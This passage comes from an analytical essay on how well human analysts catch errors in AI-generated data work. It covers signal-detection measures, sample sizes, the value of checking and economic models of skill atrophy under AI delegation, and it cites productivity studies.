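Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In Excel, the formula `=NORM.S.INV(0.8)-NORM.S.INV(0.1)` gives 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. For the following year, the result is 0.13 − (−1.28), or about 1.4. Someone who flags wrong and correct outputs equally often has a *d*′ of zero.

| | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | *d*′ |
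|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2.1 |
| A year later | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.4 |
| A year later, if the analyst had only become slower to object | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 2.1 |
| Flagging everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

The table's third row shows why the detection rate isn't enough. An analyst who has become reluctant to object, perhaps after a few embarrassing false alarms, catches fewer errors but also flags fewer correct outputs. They can still tell the difference as well as before and only need encouragement to speak up. (The *z* of 0% or 100% is infinite, so the last two rows use a standard correction that adds half a flag to each count and one output to each total.)

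### How many errors a test needs

With only 20 wrong outputs in each round, a fall from 80% to 55% could easily be chance. If the analyst's true detection rate had stayed at about 67%, the number of errors caught would still differ by five or more between rounds about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 53 percentage points to a rise of 3. The fall in *d*′ is even less certain because *d*′ also depends on the false alarm rate, and 2 false alarms out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

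If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates before and after, the number of wrong outputs needed in each round is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 80% to 55% requires an *n* of about 51, and a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 290. If each round also includes as many correct outputs, detecting the smaller change would take one person nearly 600 checks a round, more than a manager is likely to approve.

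It is therefore better to pool results across a team. Ten analysts who each review 20 wrong outputs make 200 judgements, enough to detect a fall from 80% to about 68%. That would show whether the team is getting worse, but not which analysts are. Isolating the effect of AI takes many more people. In the earlier example, the group using AI had a detection rate 8 points lower than the group without it because of AI. Detecting that difference would take nearly 900 judgements of wrong outputs per group in each round, or about 45 analysts per group reviewing 20 each.

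These calculations treat every judgement as independent, which isn't quite true. Some analysts are better than others, so it helps to compare each one with their own earlier score. If everybody reviews the same 20 errors, the result may also depend more on which errors were chosen than on the team's skill, so a large and varied pool of errors is better.

### Telling lost skill from complacency

An analyst who catches 11 of 20 errors may lack the skill to find the other nine or may not have looked hard enough. To find out which, the manager can repeat the test with new material of equal difficulty, this time warning the analyst that some of the outputs are wrong.

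| Result after the warning | *d*′ | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 16, wrongly flags 2 | 2.1 | Complacency. The analyst can find the errors when looking for them |
| Catches 16, wrongly flags 6 | 1.4 | The analyst has become more suspicious but no better at telling wrong from right |
| Catches 11, wrongly flags 2 | 1.4 | The skill is probably missing |

The first two results would look the same if false alarms weren't counted. A difference of five catches is as uncertain here as it was between years, so this comparison also works best for a whole team.

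The first round has to resemble ordinary work, or analysts will be on guard before anyone warns them, and this is difficult when half the outputs are wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI system that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams, and those who saw more errors used it less. An analyst who finds four mistakes in the first ten queries will probably check the eleventh more carefully, so a test with this many errors may overstate how many they catch on a normal day.

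The company could instead slip a few planted errors into the real queue each week. This measures everyday checking more accurately, but collecting 20 judgements per analyst may take months. Someone also has to intercept every planted error before it reaches a decision. It seems fair to tell staff in advance that this will happen from time to time, even though the warning may make them a little more careful.

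Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions don't prevent people from following an aid's wrong advice, so a poor score after a warning may reflect complacency rather than lost skill. The manager can make the test more convincing by allowing plenty of time and paying for accuracy. Virk and Liu gave the marketing and sales staff in their study warnings and a bonus, and made them restate the AI's method in their own words. The staff still missed serious flaws, which makes a lack of skill the likelier explanation, though they had never been trained analysts.

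People may also notice an error and go along with it anyway. In Atman's experiment, residents who had classified a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate still followed the AI on what to do next 19.4% of the time. The test should ask analysts both whether they think a number is wrong and whether they would send it to the person who requested it. An analyst who doubts the number but would send it anyway needs the authority or time to hold it back.

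If the analyst still catches only 11 after a warning, with enough time and a reason to try, the manager should give them a similar problem to solve without AI. If they can't solve it, they probably lack the skill. If they solve it easily, they have the knowledge but aren't applying it to other people's queries, and they need practice at finding faults more than at writing SQL.

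## Working out what the ability to check is worth

Suppose an analyst does 40 data investigations a week. Each takes 60 minutes by hand, or 15 minutes if AI does the work and the analyst checks it, so AI saves 30 hours a week. The AI gets 5% of the investigations wrong, or two a week. Redoing an investigation takes an hour if the analyst catches the error, but the company loses ten hours if the analyst misses it, perhaps because a team acts on the wrong explanation and then has to reverse its decision.

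An analyst who catches 80% of errors will catch 1.6 a week on average and miss 0.4. These cost 1.6 hours and 4 hours, which leaves 24.4 of the 30 hours. An analyst who catches 50% will catch one and miss one, at a cost of 11 hours, and keeps 19. The better checker is therefore worth an extra 5.4 hours a week. In general, the value of a higher detection rate is:

investigations × AI error rate × (cost of a missed error − cost of a caught error) × difference in detection rate

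Here that is 40 × 0.05 × (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 5.4 hours. If a missed error takes up only one hour, the same as a caught one, both analysts keep the same 28 hours. That could be true of an error in a figure that someone glances at and forgets.

The AI's error rate matters just as much:

| AI error rate | Hours kept, catching 80% | Hours kept, catching 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.9 | 27.8 | 1.1 |
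| 5% | 24.4 | 19.0 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 18.8 | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 7.6 | −14.0 | 21.6 |

Anthropic reports an error rate of about 5% for its business analytics queries, but investigations with many steps probably go wrong more often. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. At an error rate of 20%, the weaker checker would do better to work by hand.

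This assumes that people working by hand make no mistakes. If the analyst gets 3% of investigations wrong by hand and nobody notices, those errors add 12 hours a week to the work done by hand, and AI comes out 12 hours better than in the table. The difference between the two checkers stays the same.

Suppose each false alarm takes half an hour to clear up. An analyst could raise their detection rate from 50% to 80% just by becoming more suspicious, but their false alarm rate might then rise from 10% to 40%. With 38 correct investigations a week, the extra false alarms would take 5.7 hours, slightly more than the 5.4 hours saved by catching more errors. Spending an extra minute checking each investigation adds 40 minutes a week, so it saves time overall only if it raises the detection rate by at least 3.7 percentage points.

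The ten hours lost per missed error is an average, and it may come mostly from rare disasters. If 39 missed errors out of 40 do no harm and the other leads to 400 lost hours, the average is still ten. The analyst who catches 80% of errors would miss a disastrous one about once every 100 weeks, and the analyst who catches 50% would miss one about every 40 weeks. A manager could easily see no difference between them for most of a year.

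### When a worker has no reason to check

The analyst saves the 30 hours, but other people may bear most of the cost of a missed error. Huang and colleagues build their model around this conflict of interest. A worker decides whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. The task succeeds if the AI gets it right, or if the AI gets it wrong but the worker notices and then does it correctly by hand. For a worker who delegates everything, the chance of success is:

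success = *p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × detection rate × *p*w

In the main example, the AI's chance of success, *p*ₐ, is 0.65, and the worker's chance when working by hand, *p*w, is 0.75. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%. Delegation produces more successes than manual work only if the worker detects more than about 38% of the AI's errors, because 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.38 × 0.75 is about 0.75.

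Huang and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the model, and AI now does much better than 65% on many data tasks. With an AI accuracy of 95%, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 30% raises failures from 2.0% to about 3.9% of tasks, which is still far below the 25% the worker would get wrong by hand. A real analyst may be much more accurate than this worker, though. Someone who gets 98% of tasks right by hand would have to catch about 61% of the errors made by a 95%-accurate AI just to match their own accuracy.

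Workers in the model also care about effort. A success adds 8 units to the worker's payoff and 14 to the employer's, while a failure subtracts 6 and 12. Checking subtracts up to 1 unit from the worker's payoff, depending on how hard they try. Doing the task by hand subtracts 5 × (1 − β), where β is the worker's execution efficiency, from 0 to 1. At an efficiency of 0.5, that is 2.5 units. The employer bears 30% of these effort costs, for example through higher pay.

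Verification reliability, written α, determines how many errors a worker catches for a given amount of effort. With full effort, the detection rate is 1 − 1/(1 + 2α), which is 50% when α is 0.5 and 67% when α is 1. Workers start checking only if the first bit of effort brings them more than it costs. For those who would delegate anyway, this happens when α is above:

20 / (77 + 70β)

At an efficiency of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.18. The model's formulas give these results for workers on either side of it:

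| Way of working | Errors caught | Tasks done correctly | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | None to catch | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| With AI, α = 0.15 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| With AI, α = 0.25 | 15% | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| With AI, α = 0.5 | 40% | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| With AI, α = 1 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The worker with a reliability of 0.15 rationally stops checking, gains 1.1 units and leaves the employer 1.9 units worse off than if the worker had done the work by hand. A worker just above the threshold checks, but too little to make up for the AI's errors. The employer breaks even only at a reliability of about 0.37.

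The worker who has stopped checking did so because they are bad at it, though to a manager they would look complacent. Even with full effort they would catch only 23% of errors, so telling them to try harder wouldn't bring the success rate back to 75%. They would need to get better at checking or go back to doing the task by hand.

More accurate AI can lower the share of tasks done correctly. For example, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 who is poor at checking prefers to work by hand when the AI's accuracy is 65%, and gets 75% of tasks right. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, the worker is better off delegating everything without checking, and the success rate falls to 70%.

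This can't happen once the AI is more accurate than the worker, but a very accurate AI gives workers even less incentive to check. At 95% accuracy, with the other values unchanged, a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 has no private reason to check, however good they are at it, because only one task in twenty contains an error. The employer would still benefit from some checking by anyone with a reliability above about 0.16. The failure rates of 2.0% and 3.9% therefore apply only if something other than self-interest keeps workers checking. Otherwise 5% of tasks fail, although the employer is still much better off than with manual work.

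An employer could pay people to check. Huang and colleagues consider a reward of 0.2 units for full checking effort and less for partial effort. This would lower the threshold from 0.18 to about 0.14. The employer would have to observe how much effort people put in, and some might only appear to check so they can collect the reward. A reward for finding planted errors without raising too many false alarms would be harder to cheat.

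Huang and colleagues also apply the model to data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 entirely right alone and 15 with the AI's output, while the AI alone got 14. Using AI reduced the clinician's time by about a third. The model's estimate of the clinician's detection rate is 9%, and the clinician would have needed about 28% to do as well with the AI as alone. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

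The model treats each task separately and doesn't let a worker's skill change, so linking it to atrophy is an inference. If disuse lowers verification reliability, a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 who delegates everything would check less as reliability fell, and stop completely at about 0.18. The model doesn't show that disuse lowers reliability. It also leaves out false alarms, which would make checking less attractive to both sides.

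### Whether checking can keep up with AI

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that the limit on AI's economic value will be how much of its work people can verify, not how much it can produce.

In their model, AI work adds to useful output only to the extent that people can verify it. Suppose an analyst has 30 hours a week for checking and each investigation takes ten minutes to check, so the analyst can check 180 a week. If the AI's weekly output rises from 180 investigations to 1,800, the analyst still checks 180, and the share checked falls from 100% to 10%.

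Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen, because computing makes AI work cheaper while human time stays scarce. They also expect companies to use much of the unverified work anyway. These companies keep the gains while others bear some of the harm, much as the employer bears the harm from the worker's unchecked errors. The economy could then appear to produce more and more while less of its output does what people want.

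Catalini and colleagues also model the capacity to verify as experience multiplied by time, and assume that people gain experience by doing routine work. They describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over that work and juniors don't become the experienced checkers employers will later need. Employers can't quickly make up for the missing experience by assigning more people to check.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) similarly argues that today's gains from AI depend on people who developed their judgement before AI existed. It cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants who used AI on a task it couldn't solve did about 19 percentage points worse. It also cites a relative fall of about 16% in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who reported that figure, put the gap at 19% in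 August 2026.

Fewer junior jobs today could mean fewer skilled checkers later, and no company can solve this by hiring experienced staff if its competitors have also stopped training juniors. But AI may not explain the whole decline in junior jobs, and employment figures don't measure how much the remaining juniors are learning. Some may learn faster with AI, as the customer-support agents Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied apparently did.

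The assumption that human checking can't scale depends partly on how verification is defined. Once a check becomes measurable, for example because software can run it as a pass-or-fail test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. Verification then consists only of checks that nobody has automated, so it inevitably depends on human time. A company has no reason to care about this distinction. If its data team adds an automatic count of distinct orders to every join, the test can catch a duplicated order in 10,000 queries as easily as in ten. Somebody has to know that joins can duplicate rows in order to write the test, but nobody needs to know it afterwards.

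Some manual checks don't take longer when the AI's work becomes more complicated. Comparing a revenue total with the accounts, for example, takes about a minute whether the query has three lines or 300. A team can also spend more time checking figures that will determine a budget and less on those where a missed error would do little harm.

Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They claim that human time doesn't scale without help, and they recommend investing in tools and practice that would let people verify more. They are sceptical about using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots.

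Their argument is strongest where a checker needs knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the purpose of the courier bonuses in Tomitsuka and colleagues' simulated delivery business. Counting rows would not have revealed that purpose. But the AI systems did much better once the researchers explained the bonuses in the prompt, so writing such knowledge down can prevent some errors that a person would otherwise have to catch each time. Catalini and colleagues recognise this, but stress that experts who write down what they know may be helping to automate their own jobs.

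Evidence from software companies suggests that checking already limits the gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used work records from 718 firms, up to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code updates for review. But the number of work items the firms finished did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. The researchers found no sign that the average item had become larger.

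Code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of updates needed revision. There was more code, and it may also have become worse or harder to follow, so firms might relieve the bottleneck by improving the code as well as by adding reviewers. The study shows that review hadn't kept up at these firms by March 2026, but it doesn't show that review can't keep up.

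Data teams that have no equivalent of code review may have the opposite problem. If such a team produces 30% more analyses, its manager won't have a growing backlog of unreviewed work as a warning. The extra analyses and their errors will go straight to decision-makers.

### Measured gains

AI makes the analyst in the 40-investigation example four times as fast, but most of the gains that researchers have measured are smaller. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 AI models. They did tasks from their professions, such as analysing an experiment or evaluating contracts. They earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

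People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, mainly because they worked faster. Their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. The gains were large on analytical and writing tasks, but much smaller, and could have been chance, on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as extracting data from long PDFs and running statistical tests. Participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, so the experiment probably understates what today's AI agents can do on such tasks.

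If AI made the analyst 1.81 times as fast instead of four times, each investigation would take 33 minutes and the weekly saving would be about 18 hours instead of 30. The time lost to errors would not change. The analyst who catches 80% of errors would still save about 12 hours net, and the one who catches 50% about 7. Checking ability therefore matters more to the case for using AI when AI saves less time. A fall in the detection rate from 80% to 50% would remove 44% of the net saving, compared with 22% when AI saves 30 hours.

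Merali also had graders score what the AI models produced on their own for the analytical and writing tasks. The strongest models scored about 5 to 6, but people using them averaged about 4.3, roughly the same as people using weaker models. People working without AI averaged 3.5. Participants seem to have improved the weaker models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse.

A detection rate doesn't capture the harm done when a checker wrongly rejects a good answer and replaces it with a worse one. Being able to check includes knowing when to leave an answer alone. A grade of 5 doubled participants' pay, which gave them good reason to keep a strong answer, so they may not have recognised how good it was. They may also have given the AI poorer instructions than the researchers did.

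In an older trial by METR, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each task. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

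The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. They knew their projects well and had high standards, which left less room for AI to help. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models, so the 19% slowdown is not a guide to current tools. The more lasting lesson is that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, so an employer would learn more from timing the work than from asking the people who do it.

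In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and was meant to update the first trial's result. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and 47 new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both results are also consistent with no change. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Employers who want to test unassisted performance may meet the same reluctance.

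AI may also save time on work that wasn't very valuable. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. But the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were increases of only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap exists partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an unimportant dashboard. Likewise, the 30 hours AI saves the analyst are worth 30 hours only if the analyst spends them on something as valuable as the original work.

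These are self-reports, and METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. In another study, METR (2026) had an AI model estimate from transcripts how long its staff's tasks would have taken without AI. For seven people in January 2026, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the staff members' real productivity gains.

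Newer models have increased the gains. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, researchers gave people eight hours to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

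METR also examined whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to check, so the gain could be smaller for an analyst who has to explain why sales fell.

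Neither Merali's experiment nor METR's developer trials tracked how much work missed errors later caused for other people, so an employer has to estimate this itself. It could list the last dozen AI errors found after a report went out and add up the hours everyone spent fixing them. The list will leave out errors nobody has found yet. With only a dozen cases, one mistake that took unusually long to fix could also double the average, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation without it.

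## Deciding how much routine work to hand over

An analyst who catches 80% of AI errors today may catch fewer in five years if AI writes nearly all their queries until then. Handing over routine work saves time now, but some of the harm comes later, when the analyst's skill has faded. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this trade-off for a single worker. Caosun and Aral published the model in April 2026 and have since revised it, according to *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026). The equations here are from the April version.

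### What the worker produces

If *S* is the worker's skill and *u* is usage intensity, the worker's output is:

output = (1 − *u*)*S* + (α − γ*u*)*u* + β*Su*

The term (1 − *u*)*S* is output from tasks the worker does without AI. The term (α − γ*u*)*u* is the part of AI's contribution that doesn't depend on the worker's skill. Here α measures how much AI adds on the tasks that suit it best, and γ how quickly the benefit shrinks as the worker gives it less suitable ones. The last term, β*Su*, is the part of AI's contribution that does depend on skill, for example because a skilled analyst notices a faulty join in an AI's query. (In Huang and colleagues' model, α and β stand for different things.)

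A worker's skill gradually approaches their full potential multiplied by (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of tasks they give to AI. Someone who gives AI a quarter of their tasks ends up with three quarters of their potential skill. At a learning rate of 0.3 a year, half the gap between current skill and this final level closes in about 2.3 years, whether skill is rising or falling.

### A loss the worker would accept

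In the simplest case, the skill-neutral one, β is 1. Handing over a task then reduces the worker's unaided output by as much as their skill adds to the AI's work, so skill matters equally at any level of use. Suppose the worker's full potential, α and γ are all 1, and the discount rate is 0.1, so output a year from now counts about 10% less than output today.

Handing over one more percentage point of tasks eventually costs one percentage point of skill. The loss builds up slowly, so the worker counts it as less than an immediate, permanent loss of the same size. The fraction is the learning rate divided by the learning rate plus the discount rate, or 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The best usage is therefore:

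*u* = (α − 0.75) / 2γ = 12.5%

A decision-maker with a discount rate of 0.33 counts the loss at only 0.48 (0.3 / 0.63) and chooses 26% usage. The table shows what happens to a worker who starts at full potential in each case.

| | 12.5% usage, at the start | 12.5% usage, long run | 26% usage, at the start | 26% usage, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Output from unaided work | 0.875 | 0.766 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
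| AI's contribution regardless of skill | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AI's contribution that depends on skill | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Total output (1 without AI) | 1.109 | 0.984 | 1.19 | 0.93 |

At 12.5% usage, output starts about 11% above the level without AI, drops below it after roughly seven years and settles 1.6% below it. At 26% usage, output starts 19% above that level, drops below it after about four and a half years and settles 7% below it.

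A well-informed worker with a discount rate of 0.1 would still choose the 12.5%, because the early gains are large compared with the later losses. At that rate, the whole path is worth about 16% of one year's output more than never using AI. Warning this worker about atrophy wouldn't change the decision, because the calculation already accounts for atrophy. Caosun and Aral suggest that entry-level financial analysts who draft with AI may be in this position, but they offer this as an example and haven't measured it.

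### When the manager decides

Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where a worker would have been better off over their whole career without AI. This can't happen to a worker who chooses their own usage with foresight, because they could choose not to use AI. It can happen when a manager chooses for them, because the manager gets the early gain and leaves before most of the loss arrives. A discount rate of 0.33 corresponds to a manager who expects to stay about three years, and 0.1 to a worker planning ten years ahead.

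With the numbers above, a worker with a discount rate of 0.1 is worse off than without AI once usage passes 25%. The manager's 26% is therefore just inside the trap. At that level, the worker loses about 3% of one year's output compared with having no AI, and 19% compared with the usage they would have chosen. The loss grows quickly as usage rises. At 40% usage, the worker loses 60% of a year's output compared with having no AI.

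These figures count output as the worker's own gain. That is roughly true for a freelancer but less so for a salaried analyst, who may benefit little from the extra output and still have weaker skills in the next job.

A manager with a long horizon can also cause the trap by ignoring what the skill is worth to the worker outside the job, such as better prospects elsewhere or the satisfaction of understanding things. Suppose this adds 20% to the value of the worker's skill. The worker would now choose 5% usage. A firm that ignores this and sets usage at 12.5% leaves the worker slightly worse off than without AI, even though the firm and the worker both have a discount rate of 0.1.

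Caosun and Aral expect workers with other job options to resist more successfully. A software engineer in a city with many employers can leave if the job erodes their skill, which gives them much more leverage than an engineer in a company town. But workers can also be more impatient than their employers. A junior analyst whose promotion depends on this quarter's output may use more AI than their employer would want.

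One remedy, proposed by Caosun and Aral, is to tie managers' bonuses or promotions to how their staff's skills develop, so that managers care about what happens after they move on. Share awards that vest over several years similarly tie executives' pay to later results. The approach requires testing staff directly, which the Tuck School of Business also recommends in a discussion of research by Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor.

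### When experts and novices drift apart

When β is above 1, AI is worth more to skilled people, so they use it more. If they lose skill as a result, they use AI less and recover their skill. Novices practise first and use AI more as their skill grows. Workers with the same potential end up at the same skill level.

When β is below 1, AI helps novices most. They use it heavily, get little practice and then have more reason to use it. Experts gain less from it, so they use it less and stay in practice. If this effect is strong enough, the two groups separate permanently. In Caosun and Aral's example, workers have a potential of 5 and learn at a slow rate of 0.1. Those who start with a skill above about 1.67 reach their full potential and stop using AI, while those who start below it end up with no skill and produce 1.5, entirely through AI.

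This example works only if people are short-sighted, because the model's threshold of 1.67 applies to someone who always chooses the AI usage that produces the most today. A beginner with no skill and a discount rate of 0.1 would do better to refuse AI, because their discounted lifetime output would be 25 without it and 15 if they relied on it completely. But real beginners are often short-sighted, or have managers who are. The threshold rises as the person deciding puts more weight on the present, so a junior who would become an expert under their own plan might learn nothing under a more short-sighted manager's.

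*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models workers who adjust their reliance on AI according to how well recent tasks went, without planning ahead. In the model, their initial skill and reliance determine where they end up, and a more capable AI changes which starting points lead to which outcome.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) finds a similar split, caused by differences in people's ability to check AI output. In its model, a person with no skill judges AI output no better than chance, and accuracy rises with skill. Suppose the AI works 95% of the time and people make an effort only if they think the chance of failure is above 20%. A novice who can't tell good outputs from bad always puts that chance at 5%, so they never make an effort and never learn. An expert recognises the failures, does those tasks by hand and gets some practice.

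Experts don't get much of that practice, though. If the AI is 95% reliable, the expert works by hand on one task in twenty, and at 99% on one in a hundred. An expert's skill could fade too if maintaining it takes more practice than that.

A manager can get a rough idea of whether AI rewards or replaces expertise by comparing how much experienced and junior staff use it on the same kind of task. Caosun and Aral suggest that AI probably rewards expertise if experienced staff use it more, and probably replaces expertise if juniors do. The comparison can mislead, since juniors may simply like new tools more.

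### Why more reliable AI makes skill harder to keep

In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI never breaks down. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an AI that can, and separates its capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). When the AI fails, the worker does the task alone. The firm chooses engagement, the share of the work that goes through the worker even when AI could do it better.

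In their model, a worker loses skill when AI does the work and gains it by staying involved, provided the AI sometimes fails and so gives them a chance to practise alone. The engagement needed to keep skill steady is:

erosion rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + erosion rate)

In one of their numerical examples, the erosion rate is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5. With those values, the formula gives:

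| How often the AI fails | Engagement needed to keep skill steady |
|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 98% |

This quantifies Bainbridge's point that the most reliable systems may require the most practice. But when workers can't leave, a firm engages them less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it needs their skill less often. The firm doesn't consider how capable the AI will be when it works, because in this model the worker's skill matters only when the AI is down.

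The exact percentages depend on the debatable assumption that someone fully engaged with an AI that never failed would learn nothing. But an analyst can learn a lot by writing queries by hand, whether or not the AI is working. Singh and colleagues tried other assumptions about learning, and the engagement needed still rises with the AI's reliability under many of them, but not all.

Two other assumptions limit how far the model applies to data work. The first is that workers who are already as good as the AI keep their skill however little they practise, so the model can't show experts losing theirs. The second is that failures are obvious when they happen, as when an AI system is down for an afternoon. Validation has to catch errors that aren't obvious, such as an AI system counting an order twice.

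### What happens when workers can leave

A firm that pays for practice may lose the benefit if the worker takes the skill to a competitor. Economists have long expected this risk to discourage firms from training people in general skills such as SQL. Singh and colleagues find that the risk does discourage such training when workers give little thought to how much a job will teach them.

When workers care a lot about learning, and firms pay similar salaries for similar jobs, a firm can attract people by offering work that builds skill. A firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and take the fewest resources to bring up to a useful standard. A firm competing for staff may instead favor people whose skill is just below the AI's level, because extra skill raises their future pay most and the firm loses little output by involving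 them.

Two identical firms can also end up behaving differently. In one example, one firm keeps its workers fully engaged, while the other doesn't engage its workers at all and later hires from the same pool of trained people. The first firm earns 7.465 per worker and the second earns 7.732, about 4% more. A data team that trains its analysts well may therefore be paying to train people who will check AI output for its competitors, unless its reputation for training helps it hire.

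Analysts can take their SQL skills to another job, so they have a reason to protect them. That portability gives the firm a reason to invest in those skills only if analysts choose jobs partly for what they will learn. An employer that wants to attract candidates this way has to tell them how much of the work they will do themselves.

### When more assistance lowers total output

Aouad and colleagues find two ways that better AI can reduce what a whole group of workers produces. One is by leaving fewer of them skilled. Suppose 80% of a team is skilled and produces 10 reports a week each, while the rest produce 5, for an average of 9. Better AI raises those rates to 11 and 6. But if people now make less effort and only half the team stays skilled, the average falls to 8.5, even though AI has raised output at each level of skill.

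In their model, this happens only if skill fades quickly without effort and the loss of skill is large compared with the direct gain from AI. They expect it more with new or advanced skills than with basic ones, which people rarely forget. An analyst, for example, would be more at risk of forgetting how to run a recently learned statistical test than how to filter a table.

The other way is through reliability, and it requires no loss of skill. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and doing it by hand takes effort worth 0.2. The worker must decide how much effort to make before knowing whether the AI has worked. If the AI works 79% of the time, the worker does the task anyway as insurance, and every task is completed. If it works 81% of the time, the worker leaves it to the AI, and 19% of tasks fail. Even at 95% reliability, output is lower than when the AI was too unreliable to trust. The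 worker is better off because they save the effort, but whoever needs the finished work gets less of it.

Huang and colleagues' model has a similar drop. Aouad and colleagues add that the drop can also happen when the AI's reliability stays the same and its work gets better whenever it succeeds, because people put less effort into all tasks, including those where the AI will fail. Whether they cut their effort too much depends on how quickly the returns to extra effort diminish.

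The drop disappears if people can judge the AI's output perfectly before deciding how much effort to make. They would redo only the failures, and better AI would always help. At least in this model, then, whether better AI leads to better results depends on people's ability to check its output.

### If AI keeps improving

Caosun and Aral's least realistic assumption is that the quality of AI stays fixed. In the skill-neutral case, the 1.6% long-run loss disappears once that quality (α) passes 1.25. The worker then uses AI for more than a quarter of their tasks and has less than 75% of their potential skill, but still produces more than before.

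A steady rise in α can keep output from ever falling below the level without AI. If α starts at 1 and rises by 0.05 a year, the worker with a discount rate of 0.1 increases their usage from 12.5% to 37.5% over ten years. Their output stays at least about 9% above the level without AI and is 13% above it after ten years. Even a rise of 0.01 a year keeps this worker's output above that level. Under the manager with a discount rate of 0.33, a rise of 0.05 a year also prevents any loss of output, so the worker escapes the trap if output is all they care about, though they would still have preferred to use less AI.

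The conclusions about falling output are therefore fragile, but the conclusion about falling skill gets stronger as AI improves, because people use better AI more. After ten years in this example, the worker's skill has fallen to 71% of its starting level, so on a day without AI they produce 29% less than they did before they started using it. The model doesn't include the harm from errors they no longer notice.

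Nobody has measured α for data analysts, so an employer can't tell how closely the model's numbers match a real workplace. Anthropic's engineers, for example, reported using Claude in 59% of their work in 2025. The model predicts that a worker with that usage would eventually produce 35% less than without AI if α is 1, but 20% more if α is 1.93, in which case 59% would be the best choice.

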